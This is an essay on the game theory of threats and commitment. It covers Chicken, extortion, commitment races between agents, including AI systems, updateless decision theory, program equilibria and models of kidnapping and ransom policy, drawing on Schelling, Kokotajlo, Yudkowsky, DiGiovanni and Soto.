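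Such a record has to be long if the safe rate is high. Suppose a driver in Chicken swerves 97% of the time and others judge her by her last 20 encounters. In 54% of cases she will have swerved all 20 times, and they will conclude that she always does. For a 95% chance of at least one refusal in those 20, she would have to swerve only about 86% of the time, and her average payoff against somebody who never swerves would fall from about −4 to about −15.

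In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) proved that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, a randomised commitment that would be ideal if everyone knew the exact odds fails when observers have to estimate them from a limited number of past moves. Their remedy is to move the odds slightly inside the safe region. The player making the commitment loses less from this adjustment as observers see more moves.

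The target may also have trouble seeing what the other side has demanded. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) analyses a claimant who takes a share of some resources and a responder who cannot see exactly how much he took. If she always let the claim stand, he would take more, so in equilibrium they sometimes fight, even though each knows exactly what the other wants. The risk of a fight is greater when she sees the claims less clearly. When they meet repeatedly, she can deter large claims if he also sees the evidence she is acting on, but deterrence may be impossible if only she sees it.

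The employee in *Probabilistic Negotiation* had a simpler problem. Before his annual review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but that the chance of his staying would be 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. He didn't let his boss see the roll, because he didn't want to give extra notice if the result meant leaving.

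He had offered to prove that the roll was honest by giving his boss a coded fingerprint of a secret number in advance, then using that number to generate the result. This would have shown that he hadn't changed the number later, but he could still have picked one that he knew would make him stay. To prevent that, his boss would have had to contribute a number too. The boss thought no proof was necessary. The employee ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, and one reader warned that in most other workplaces he would have got a reputation for playing nasty games when he didn't get his way.

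## What if threateners make themselves unable to respond to refusal?

Refusing to pay deters only threateners who take refusal into account. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot than if he is calm and clever, because the householder would expect a calm and clever man to back down. But if householders pay people who seem beyond persuasion, the calm man has a reason to become like that, or appear to.

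An unresponsive threatener makes the same threat whatever the target's policy is. So far the number of such threateners has been taken as fixed, but it may depend on how the target treats them.

### The boulder puzzle

Samin's post advised readers to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if nothing they did would change its behaviour. He argued that people who follow this advice get fewer stones thrown at them. A reader combined this with his advice to refuse when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Together, they seem to imply the absurd conclusion that a driver should not swerve for a boulder rolling towards her, because she knows nothing about its payoffs. She would swerve for the boulder, and also for a charging animal too stupid to predict her. But then anyone who wants her to swerve has an incentive to pass for a boulder or an animal,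 or to avoid thinking about how she will respond.

Samin replied that he had used "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He asked for a realistic case in which the puzzle would cause trouble.

Bandits may be such a case. Suppose they demand half of a farmer's wheat and say they will kill him if he refuses. If they would otherwise have killed him and taken all of it, their demand isn't strictly a threat, and one forum reader understood Yudkowsky to accept this. The reader pointed out that all bandits should then act as if they would happily kill the farmer, including those who wouldn't. The farmer therefore has to work out which bandits are making a threat before he can follow a policy of refusing threats.

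### Messengers without authority

Another reader of Samin's post thought that an agent needn't make itself unable to respond to refusal if it can send its offer through someone with no power to discuss terms. Companies do this when they employ customer service staff to turn people away. Schelling described a purer version, in which a messenger carries an offer with a deadline and is too far from his employer to get new instructions before the deadline.

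Suppose the extortionist sends a boy to burn the shop at six o'clock unless he has been given the 10, and then takes a train out of town. If the shopkeeper had seen only a one in ten chance that the extortionist would burn the shop himself, refusing would have cost her 5 on average, and she would have refused even if she followed CDT. Now refusing will cost her 50, so a CDT shopkeeper pays. But the commitment also makes the threat riskier for the extortionist. When he was probably bluffing, a refusal cost him 0.2 on average, so the threat was worth making if she paid more than 2% of the time. Now a refusal costs him the full 2, so the threat is worth making only if she pays more than one time in six.

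In an older forum discussion of this tactic, Yudkowsky doubted that it could work between fully rational agents. He asked why a delegate with fewer choices should be more powerful than an employer who has more but declines to use some of them, and why the other side should treat the two differently. One answer was that the delegate is easier to believe. Customers accept that a cashier can't give a discount, but they are less likely to believe that the owner will turn down a sale that would still make him money. Even if the owner were a program, letting customers read his source code might not help, since a program can display one set of instructions and follow another. Someone else added that customers often can't tell which restrictions on staff a business really needs and which it imposed to wear them down.

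Another weakness of a commitment that relies on a third party is that the target may bargain with the third party. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets somebody $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. The buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller can't afford to track them all down. The shopkeeper might similarly give the boy 3 to go home. An extortionist who foresees this will hire someone with a reputation for never renegotiating.

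### Who sent the boulder?

One reply to the puzzle, which a reader proposed and Samin agreed with, is that the target should consider who sent the boulder and whether any agent stands to gain from her giving in. If a man turns himself into a rock for one encounter and then turns back to enjoy the proceeds, she is dealing with a man throughout. If he sends a minion, she is dealing with him and not the minion.

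This is convincing when the shopkeeper can see the sender. The boy can't respond to a refusal, but the extortionist could have taken her refusal into account before sending him. Mechanical blackmail already had this structure, since the blackmailer couldn't stop his program once it was running. Whether someone thinks Fiona should have refused or paid there, they have no reason to judge the shopkeeper differently.

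However, the target may not be able to tell that someone sent the boulder. Suppose two people are dropped in different parts of a wilderness and will share a prize when they meet. One radios that she is on a hilltop and that her receiver has broken. The other can't argue with her, so he spends two days hiking to her, and learns afterwards that she broke the receiver on purpose. The reader who wanted to look past the boulder granted that a target can be deceived this way, and expected smarter agents to do it often. He considered this a problem of uncertainty about which game one is in, not a problem for LDT. That may be right, but the target still has to decide what to do without knowing whether he is being deceived.

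### Boulders made long ago

Samin's rule against swerving for manufactured boulders applies even if the maker never thought about LDT agents and only expected agents in general to swerve.

A family might bring up its sons to enjoy burning the shops of people who don't pay. The grandfather started this because he saw that shopkeepers paid men who seemed to enjoy it. His grandson has never thought about the matter and would in fact enjoy the fire. Under Samin's rule, he still counts as a manufactured boulder, and the shopkeeper should refuse him.

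It isn't clear that FDT recommends this. In a much older discussion, a forum writer considered a rock bearing a demand for nine-tenths of the money, which an AI called Clippy might have left for others to find. If Clippy left it there after working out how you would respond, your decision has some influence on whether the rock is there. If Clippy didn't reason about you, the rock would be there whatever you decided, and refusing gains you nothing. The grandfather is closer to the second case. He was judging the shopkeepers of his own day, and unless they decided in much the same way as today's shopkeeper does, her refusal would never have changed his mind and loses her 50 instead of 10. Her refusal might still affect how the grandson raises his own sons.

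Samin also stated a better test, which is whether giving in sends more boulders your way. This test can give a different answer from asking about motives. Suppose nobody in the family had planned anything, and vengeful families had prospered because people paid them. No one would have made these boulders to influence anybody, but each payment would still help produce more of them.

### How many boulders does giving in attract?

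Suppose a share *s* of the extortionists a shopkeeper meets will threaten her whatever her policy is, and burn her shop if she refuses. The rest threaten her only if they expect her to pay. As before, refusing is better only if it prevents more than four-fifths of the threats, so *s* has to be below 0.2.

With one such man among ten extortionists, *s* is 0.1 and refusing is better. But if she can see that he is unresponsive, paying him and refusing the other nine seems better still. This costs her only 10 in all, as long as the others stay as they are. Once they know that she pays only unresponsive extortionists, however, any who can become unresponsive for less than the 10 she pays will do so. Suppose five of the nine can.

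| Policy | Who threatens her | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | All ten | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | The original unresponsive man | 50 |
| Pay the unresponsive, before others adapt | The original unresponsive man | 10 |
| Pay the unresponsive, after others adapt | Him and the five who have bound themselves | 60 |
| Pay only the original unresponsive man | The original unresponsive man | 10 |

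Paying unresponsive extortionists is still better than refusing everyone if fewer than four extortionists make themselves unresponsive for each one who was unresponsive to begin with. Swerving to avoid rocks on a mountain road is well within this limit, since very few people roll rocks at cars to make them swerve.

If the shopkeeper announces that she will refuse everyone before the five bind themselves, they have no reason to do it. If she announces it afterwards, *s* has already risen from 0.1 to 0.6, and refusing all six will cost her 300, whereas paying them would cost 60. An updateless shopkeeper would still refuse if the five had based their decision on a prediction of what she would do. But if they had predicted correctly, they wouldn't have bound themselves, so she can only end up in this position if they predicted wrongly or ignored what she would do.

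### When she can't tell which boulders are natural

The last policy in the table is the best, but it requires her to recognise the original man. Suppose she identifies and refuses a newly bound extortionist half the time, and pays him otherwise. He expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so anyone who can bind himself for less than 4 will do it. She would have to identify five in six to deter people who could bind themselves for nothing. She may also mistake the original man for an impostor. If she does so one time in ten, her average loss from him rises from 10 to 14.

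People whose demands aren't threats may be able to help her. A lender who would repossess the house anyway has good reason to show the borrower what the house would sell for. Similarly, when both sides in Wolitzky's model claim a share of the resources, each is better off if the other sees more precisely how large its claims are.

If she can't distinguish them at all, she can treat them alike and randomise. Samin suggested this for a world in which some agents can turn into animals. When an animal charges, you would sometimes put it to sleep with a tranquilliser gun instead of getting out of its way. For the shopkeeper, the safe rate of payment is higher than it was for ordinary threats, because an extortionist now has to recover the cost of binding himself. If this cost is *k*, the formula becomes

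*q*\* = (*B* + *c* + *k*) / (*G* + *c*),

which for the extortionist is (2 + *k*)/12.

| Cost of becoming unresponsive | Highest safe rate of payment | Her average loss from the original man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 43 |
| 1 | 25% | 40 |
| 4 | 50% | 30 |
| 8 | 83% | 17 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

When binding is expensive, she can usually give in to boulders without asking where they came from. When it costs almost nothing, possible impostors force her to refuse the original man most of the time, although refusing him does her no good in itself.

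She needn't deter everybody either. Suppose one of the other nine can bind himself at no cost and the rest only at a cost of 8. If she pays slightly less than 83% of the time, he threatens her and the rest don't, so she faces two boulders and loses about 33 in all. To deter him too, she would have to pay less than 17% of the time, and she would then lose about 43 to the original man alone.

### Punishing rocks

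Targets can also make themselves unable to respond to threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 forum question, quotes Yudkowsky's argument for doing so. He adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100 if either uses it. A player might threaten to nuke anyone who doesn't cooperate, while defecting himself. But he would have no reason to nuke a rock that always defects, because the rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should respond to offers that benefit both sides but be as unresponsive as a rock to threats. It should never do worse than a rock would, unless it meets someone willing to take a loss to punish particular decision algorithms.

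The user answered that he would have a good reason to nuke rocks, because his other victims would see that turning into a rock doesn't save anyone and would go on surrendering. Their surrenders would be worth losing 100 now and then.

Whether the threatener gains from this policy depends on how much he loses by punishing. Suppose he gets 5 from a victim who cooperates while he defects, and 1 when both defect. He then gains from threatening a victim only if the chance of surrender is above 101/105, or about 96%, so he loses by this policy if more than about one victim in 26 refuses. The arsonist loses only 2 by burning a shop, so he gains from his threats until five shopkeepers in six refuse.

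This threatener ignores each individual refusal, but he still responds to how common refusal is, because his gains from the victims who surrender have to cover his losses from nuking rocks. A victim who refuses alone gets −100 instead of the 0 she would get by surrendering. If more than a twenty-sixth of the victims reason as she does and he can foresee it, he has no reason to threaten any of them. LDT's advice to her therefore depends on how many others decide as she does, which neither Yudkowsky's argument nor the user's reply specifies.

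### When threateners will bind themselves

Suppose that an extortionist gains 10 when a shopkeeper pays and loses 2 when he burns a shop. Suppose also that 80% of shopkeepers pay extortionists they believe to be unresponsive, but that shopkeepers recognize and refuse a quarter of those who have only just bound themselves. An extortionist who binds himself then collects from 60% of the shops he threatens and burns the rest, for an average gain of 5.2 per shop. He will bind himself if it costs less than that. His gain would fall to 0.4 if shopkeepers recognized three-quarters of the newly bound, to 1.6 if only 40% paid extortionists they believed to be unresponsive, or to 2 if burning a shop cost him 10.

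He may also have to bind himself only once. A man who trains himself to enjoy arson, or gains a reputation for it, can use that to threaten every shop in town. With ten shops he would gain 52, so even an expensive transformation would be worthwhile. Threateners are therefore most likely to make themselves unresponsive when they can do it cheaply and secretly, lose little by carrying out their threats, and have many potential victims known to give in to unresponsive threateners.

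Targets can change some of this. If they can trace messengers to their employers and hold the employers responsible for the damage, sending a messenger no longer hides anything and the employers have more to lose by carrying out the threat. When the threatener has staked his reputation, Schelling suggests that the target dispute what he committed himself to. If his audience can't tell exactly what would count as backing down, he may be able to back down without losing face, and the target can help by giving him an excuse.

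A target can also make sure she has nothing to concede. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and the signs on some trucks saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. Numbered tickets that nobody can erase protect police officers in a similar way, because a driver gains nothing by threatening an officer who has already written down the licence number. Even a robber who could bind himself to a threat with no downside would have no reason to do it if he knew the clerk couldn't open the vault.

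A target's policy of refusing can deter a threatener only if he knows about it before he binds himself to carry out the threat. The target's best protection is to commit irrevocably to refusing before the threatener commits, but the threatener has the same reason to commit first.

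## What happens when both sides try to commit first?

If a shopkeeper and an extortionist can each gain by committing first, both have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this pressure could lead otherwise capable agents into disaster.

He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers do. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects its reputation to suffer too much, because it doesn't care that somebody created the threat on purpose. When two of these agents meet, the one that has already committed itself can dictate terms to the other.

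Both agents would do better if they learned more before committing. But an agent that waits may find that the other has already committed, so Kokotajlo expects them to commit while they still know little about bargaining or about each other. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily for her, she couldn't bind herself to do it.

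### What "first" means

An agent can commit first without committing earlier in time. Suppose one company writes a bargaining program in January, another writes one in June, and the two programs are to divide $10. Before making a demand, the January program predicts that the June program will insist on $9, so it settles for $1. The June program takes no account of its opponent. In Kokotajlo's sense, the June program moved first, because the January program's choice depended on the June program's choice and not the other way round.

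A program can therefore win by computing less. If it has no information about its opponent, the opponent can't influence its choice, and a better-informed opponent that always makes the best reply will give in.

If two programs each wait to choose until they have simulated the other, each simulation begins by simulating the first program again, and neither calculation ends. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, illustrates a related limit with ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap, jump and land on one foot. One girl tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If two robots played it, each able to read the other's program, at least one would be unable to predict the other's move in time. Otherwise, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible.

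Gibbard also explains why two drivers in Chicken will crash if each reasons as though she were moving first. A driver may be convinced that she will do whatever is rational and that the other driver will foresee it. Then if she is in fact going to drive straight, he expects her to. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to drive straight, he would have expected it and swerved. Gibbard compares her to a prizewinner who is slow but reliable at arithmetic. The prizewinner has won $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Since she is reliable, if she is going to mark $130, that is the total, but it would be wishful thinking to mark it for that reason.

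If a driver's opponent simulates her and makes the best reply, she can make him swerve by driving straight. Committing early is therefore most tempting to agents who believe that others are studying them, and it goes wrong when the others have stopped paying attention. A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver can put on a blindfold, and then the other driver can't influence him by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the blindfolded driver will act on his prior expectations whatever the other driver does. If two blindfolded drivers each expect the other to swerve, they will also crash.

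### Two definitions of bullying

A commitment race can end badly even when neither side wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would allow, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

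Both solutions are based on how much each side would gain compared with having no agreement. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable agreement.

Suppose the two systems can share 90 units of energy if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. The first has no use for more than 45 units. The Nash solution gives them 45 each, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 30 and the second 60, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If the first system insists on the Nash solution and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they claim 105 units between them, 15 more than are available, so both get nothing.

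Either system could have avoided this by accepting both standards. But if others know that a system accepts both, they will offer it whichever standard gives it less.

Some readers suggested conditional commitments, such as a promise to punish bullies with exceptions for agents that have other reasonable standards. Kokotajlo answered that it may take a long time to think of all the right exceptions. Meanwhile, the agent may realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it commits to. If it cares only about consequences, it will make an exception for that opponent too, and so give in.

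### Would a good reasoner yield?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. He would treat an early demand for $6 out of $10 as he would any unfair demand, by accepting it just rarely enough that the other player gained nothing by making it. He was also suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should get $9. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended the same doubt here.

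Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on preventing conflict between AI systems, thinks this comparison overlooks an important difference. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would like to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and they only need a way to rely on each other. In Chicken or the ultimatum game, several outcomes are better for both players than a fight, but they disagree about which one to choose. More intelligence would help them find such outcomes, but it could also help each player press for the one it prefers.

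Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about ideally rational agents, but he wasn't confident that people would build them. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably recommend CDT, EDT or the best replies of standard game theory, and an agent following any of these could get caught in a race to commit first. An AI system might also pick up such habits early and commit before it had learned to reason better.

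Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that the problem had a good solution even in theory. He had thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to be stuck at the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. He found it equally plausible that intelligent agents would all try to win the races, or would combine racing with trading. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either. He had been describing properties a solution would need.

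In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that Yudkowsky's policy would prevent nearly all conflicts only if almost every agent in high-stakes bargaining adopted it, or if the other side chose its policy in response to yours.

He doubts that everyone will adopt the same policy. Two agents may follow the same decision theory and still reason differently, because they model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. Experience may not lead them to the same policy either, since the bargaining method that works best depends on the opponents an agent has faced. An agent whose opponents mostly gave in will learn different lessons from one whose opponents mostly held out.

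You also can't count on the other side to respond to your policy. You avoided choosing yours in response to theirs because that would have let them exploit you, and they may have done the same.

### The symmetry argument

If the shopkeeper lets her answer depend on whether the extortionist has committed to his threat, he can make her pay by committing to it, so she decides to refuse whatever he does. But if he lets his threat depend on whether she will refuse, she can prevent it by committing to refuse, so he decides to threaten her whatever she does, and to burn the shop if she refuses. Both have followed the same reasoning, and the result is that she refuses and he burns the shop. She loses 50 and he loses 2.

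Parfit came close to this argument in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", because his master will then see that further threats are useless. Parfit notes that this works only because the master foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore such a change. Later, the master forgets for a moment that his threats no longer work and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master carries out his threat, killing them both. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

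Kokotajlo suggested that an agent might protect itself with a firm rule against letting others exploit it. DiGiovanni objected that an exploiter could adopt an equally firm rule against compromising. They then agreed that the agent's rule stops anyone from profiting by threatening it, but that someone already committed to a threat may still harm it. DiGiovanni added that such a person need not be stupid, because the commitment may have been worth making at the time.

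A defender of Fiona will find this last point hard to reject, because Fiona also keeps to the policy that was best beforehand, even when a letter comes by mistake. An extortionist who burns the shop of someone who unexpectedly refuses can give the same justification, if enough other people would have paid.

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless agents, applied the argument to ideas of fairness. Suppose you think you should split $10 evenly, while the other player thinks he should get $7. You can accept his demand slightly less than five times in seven, so that he averages less than the $5 you consider fair. He can likewise accept your demand for $5 slightly less than three times in five, so that you average less than the $3 he would have left you. Each policy gives the other player a reason to change his idea of fairness, and the arithmetic favours neither policy. If you both choose at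 random, independently of each other, about 11% of the time you both refuse and get nothing.

Yudkowsky answered that he expected sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gave none of them a reason to try to be more sophisticated than the others. Soto thought this was itself an idea of fairness, which other agents might not share. An AI system that initially believed most others would simulate it and respond in whatever way served them best would have a reason to be stubborn.

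### What might break the symmetry

Committing is an easier bet for the extortionist than for the shopkeeper. He gains by binding himself if there is more than a one in six chance that she will pay, whereas she gains by committing to refuse only if this prevents more than four-fifths of the threats. He would lose this advantage if burning the shop cost him much more.

Threateners can also expect many agents to give in. Dai pointed out that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often, and that most philosophers seem to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He worried that AI systems that learned from people, or deferred to them, would be no better at resisting threats. Kokotajlo listed several reasons why AI systems might be more dangerous than people in this respect. They could commit themselves by altering their own code, and could more easily prove they had done so. Some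 might be hard to retaliate against, and some might have little use for a reputation because they don't expect to live among other powerful agents.

However, more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. DiGiovanni therefore expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, and thinks an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to risk making them. Bullying also stops being worthwhile if most opponents resist it. Kokotajlo expects many to resist, because few agents start out caring only about consequences. Evolution and culture have given people habits and norms that protect them from exploitation, and AI systems may learn similar ones. A bully that met many such agents would get into damaging fights, and other agents might join forces against it.

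Kokotajlo also thinks that an agent could reduce the danger by postponing detailed thought about possible opponents until it had found a good way to bargain. An agent that understood commitment races would also have a reason to stop choosing actions purely by their consequences.

However, most of these protections depend on what an agent expects others to do when it decides whether to commit, and it may decide before it has met any of them. In Chicken, a driver who would be hurt less by a crash can commit to going straight with less confidence that the other driver will swerve.

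| Her loss in a crash | How sure she must be that the other will swerve |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 17% |

Widespread norms of fairness would therefore deter most agents for whom a fight would be ruinous, but would do much less to deter an agent with little to lose. Kokotajlo thinks these considerations probably favour fairness overall, but is far from confident that they remove the problem. DiGiovanni also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, and mainly objects to treating this as certain.

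### Two updateless drivers

An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance, so it might seem to have no reason to race to commit first. DiGiovanni accepts that being updateless could prevent some foolish commitments. For example, an agent might bind itself to the Nash solution only because it hadn't thought of any other, whereas a suitable updateless agent could consider the alternatives later.

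But an updateless agent may also refuse to let its choice depend on the other side's demand, because responding would weaken its bargaining position. If two such agents play Chicken, neither responds to the other's decision, so they are back in the original game, in which both drivers move at once.

Each side's choice then depends on its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before learning anything about the other. A driver who is 99% sure that the other will swerve expects 3.95 from going straight, compared with 2 from an agreed coin toss. If both drivers start with that belief, they crash. They would avoid the crash only if one of them expected the other to go straight, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that their priors will be compatible in this way.

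Soto describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that responds to what it learns can avoid a crash by swerving when the other goes straight, but the other can exploit this. Ignoring what it learns preserves the agent's bargaining power but risks the crash. An agent can face this trade-off without observing anything, because it can work out what the other will probably do by thinking about the other's incentives. An agent that realises this may commit to an aggressive policy at once, for fear that further thought would persuade it to yield.

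An agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use could still be influenced by an opponent, Soto argues, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on the information at all, the agent would again be relying only on its prior.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It reacts to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't make it act against its own plans. The only exception would be an opponent that punished it for knowing something, and doing so should leave the opponent worse off.

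Soto agreed that an updateless agent can keep learning. He had meant that it decides in advance which of its actions may depend on which information, and that the right decision varies with its prior. Two agents with different priors can each follow the policy that looked best beforehand and still end up fighting. Yudkowsky's description explains how one agent avoids regretting what it learns, but not how two agents would arrive at compatible policies.

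Soto also questioned whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Greater intelligence makes it easier for a Go program to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent bargainers would likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other. He put the chance that superintelligent agents would easily avoid commitment races at less than half.

A reader proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but always uses the results of its own calculations, so it would never have a reason to stop thinking. The reader accepted that this agent would do worse in some situations. Soto replied that other agents might not adopt the same rule and might exploit those that did.

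### Revising an early commitment

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss agents that committed themselves before they had thought of some important possibility, which is different from knowing about it and thinking it unlikely. They propose that when an agent becomes aware of something new, it should revise its prior to include it and then reconsider its commitments from that revised prior. In one example, Alice discovers that the predictor she is dealing with may be crazy. She should then judge her commitments using the prior she would have had if she had known of this possibility from the start.

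In Kokotajlo's example, a system that had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could ask what it would have committed to if it had. This might prevent a war. But a critic pointed out that agents may be able to influence what others become aware of. An extortionist could draw a shopkeeper's attention to the possibility that extortionists like him are already committed to their threats. If she gives this possibility enough weight in her prior, she may conclude that she should have planned to pay all along.

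Soto thinks the proposal doesn't remove the trade-off, and that it is valuable because it identifies partial commitments that seem safe given what we now know. Researchers still disagree about how much more it can achieve. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) defends the approach and applies it to AI alignment.

### When programs can read each other

Game theorists have studied a setting in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. In a well-known example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects. DiGiovanni points out that a CDT agent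 could use this program too, because the code it submits has an ordinary causal effect on the other program, which reads the code and responds to it.

Comparing code letter by letter is fragile, since a trivial difference makes both programs defect. Some programs instead cooperate if they can prove the opponent will cooperate. Others usually simulate the opponent, but have a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation.

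Under the commitment folk theorem, two players who can make such conditional commitments can sustain any average result they could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each gets at least as much as the other could hold him to. In Chicken, a driver can always get at least −1 by swerving. Two drivers could therefore submit programs that toss a coin to decide who swerves, and that go straight if the other driver submits anything else. Each driver would average 2, and neither could gain by changing his program.

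But a program that always goes straight is also in equilibrium with one that always swerves. The first driver then gets 5 and the second gets −1. The theorem allows both results and many in between. If one driver submits the coin-toss program and the other the program that always goes straight, they crash.

The same problem can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player could use a program to demand that both cooperate 37% of the time and that the other player cooperate while the first defects the rest of the time, and threaten to always defect if the other refuses. The other player would average about 1.1, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection, while the first would average about 4.3. This is also an equilibrium. Being able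 to read each other's programs lets the players enforce an agreement, but they still have to write compatible programs before they have read each other's.

### Limiting the damage

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author still thought that if both sides raced, the proposal might keep a small overlap in their demands from leading to disaster. In the energy example, this would mean losing only part of the 90 units over the disputed 15.

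Another proposal would make commitments provisional for a fixed period. Each side would then decide whether to make its commitment binding, and could let this depend on what the others had decided. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then withdraw before they crashed. Agents might start new races over these final decisions, a risk acknowledged in the proposal.

DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to future, more capable AI systems. He thinks people should concentrate on preparing safeguards before those systems commit themselves. One such safeguard is a safe Pareto improvement, which makes conflict less harmful without deciding who should give in.

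## Do no-ransom policies reduce kidnapping and ransomware?

The United States and Britain have announced that they will make no concessions to terrorists who take their citizens hostage, in an attempt to commit themselves before a threat is made. Several other Western governments reportedly pay ransoms, though they deny it. This difference between countries is the closest thing to a field test of whether giving in attracts threats.

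### A kidnapper who might lose his temper

Game theorists modelled kidnapping before anyone had much data on it. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a kidnapper who demands a ransom from a hostage's family. Killing the hostage gains him nothing and makes his position worse if the police catch him, so a fully rational kidnapper would have no credible threat. To make the threat credible, Selten assumed that the kidnapper might kill in anger, and that this became more likely the further the offer fell short of the demand. If he demands *D* and the family offers *C*, the probability that he kills in anger is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is the probability if they offer nothing.

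Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate Selten's solution. Let *W* be the loss to the family, in money, if the hostage dies, and *r* the probability that the police catch the kidnapper, in which case the family gets its ransom back. The most that the family will pay in full is

*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × *W*/(1 − *r*),

and this is what the kidnapper demands. If *W* is $1,000,000, *a* is 25% and *r* is 20%, he asks for $250,000. The family expects to lose $200,000 by paying and $250,000 by offering nothing.

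If the police caught half of all kidnappers, the ransom would rise to $400,000, because families would be more likely to get it back. Kidnappers would still keep $200,000 on average, so better policing would deter them only through the punishment.

How often families can pay without making kidnapping worthwhile depends heavily on the punishment kidnappers expect. Suppose that prison is as bad for a kidnapper as losing $500,000 if he freed the hostage and $1,000,000 if he killed the hostage, and that killing is as bad for him as losing $100,000 even if he escapes. With a 20% chance of capture, he gains $100,000 on average from a family that pays and loses $145,000 on average from one that offers nothing. By the threshold formula, kidnapping is then worthwhile only if more than 59% of families pay. With a 5% chance of capture, the threshold falls to 24%.

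Selten assumed that the police were equally likely to catch a kidnapper whether he freed or killed his hostage. Iqbal and colleagues let the two probabilities differ. If the police search harder after a murder, the kidnapper still does best to release the hostage. But if he is more likely to be arrested after a release, perhaps because a freed hostage can identify him, killing the hostage may be rational.

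### Pledges that governments break

In Selten's model, the kidnapper has already chosen the family he will threaten. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. The government first decides how much to spend on protecting potential hostages, and terrorists then decide whether to attempt to take hostages. If they succeed, the government chooses whether to concede.

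In *Terrorism & game theory* (2003), Sandler and Arce describe what a pledge to refuse concessions needs to work. The terrorists have to believe it, and they must have nothing to gain from taking hostages except concessions. The government has to know in advance what it will lose by refusing, and must spend enough on protection to make attempted seizures fail. Sandler and Arce consider each of these conditions doubtful in practice.

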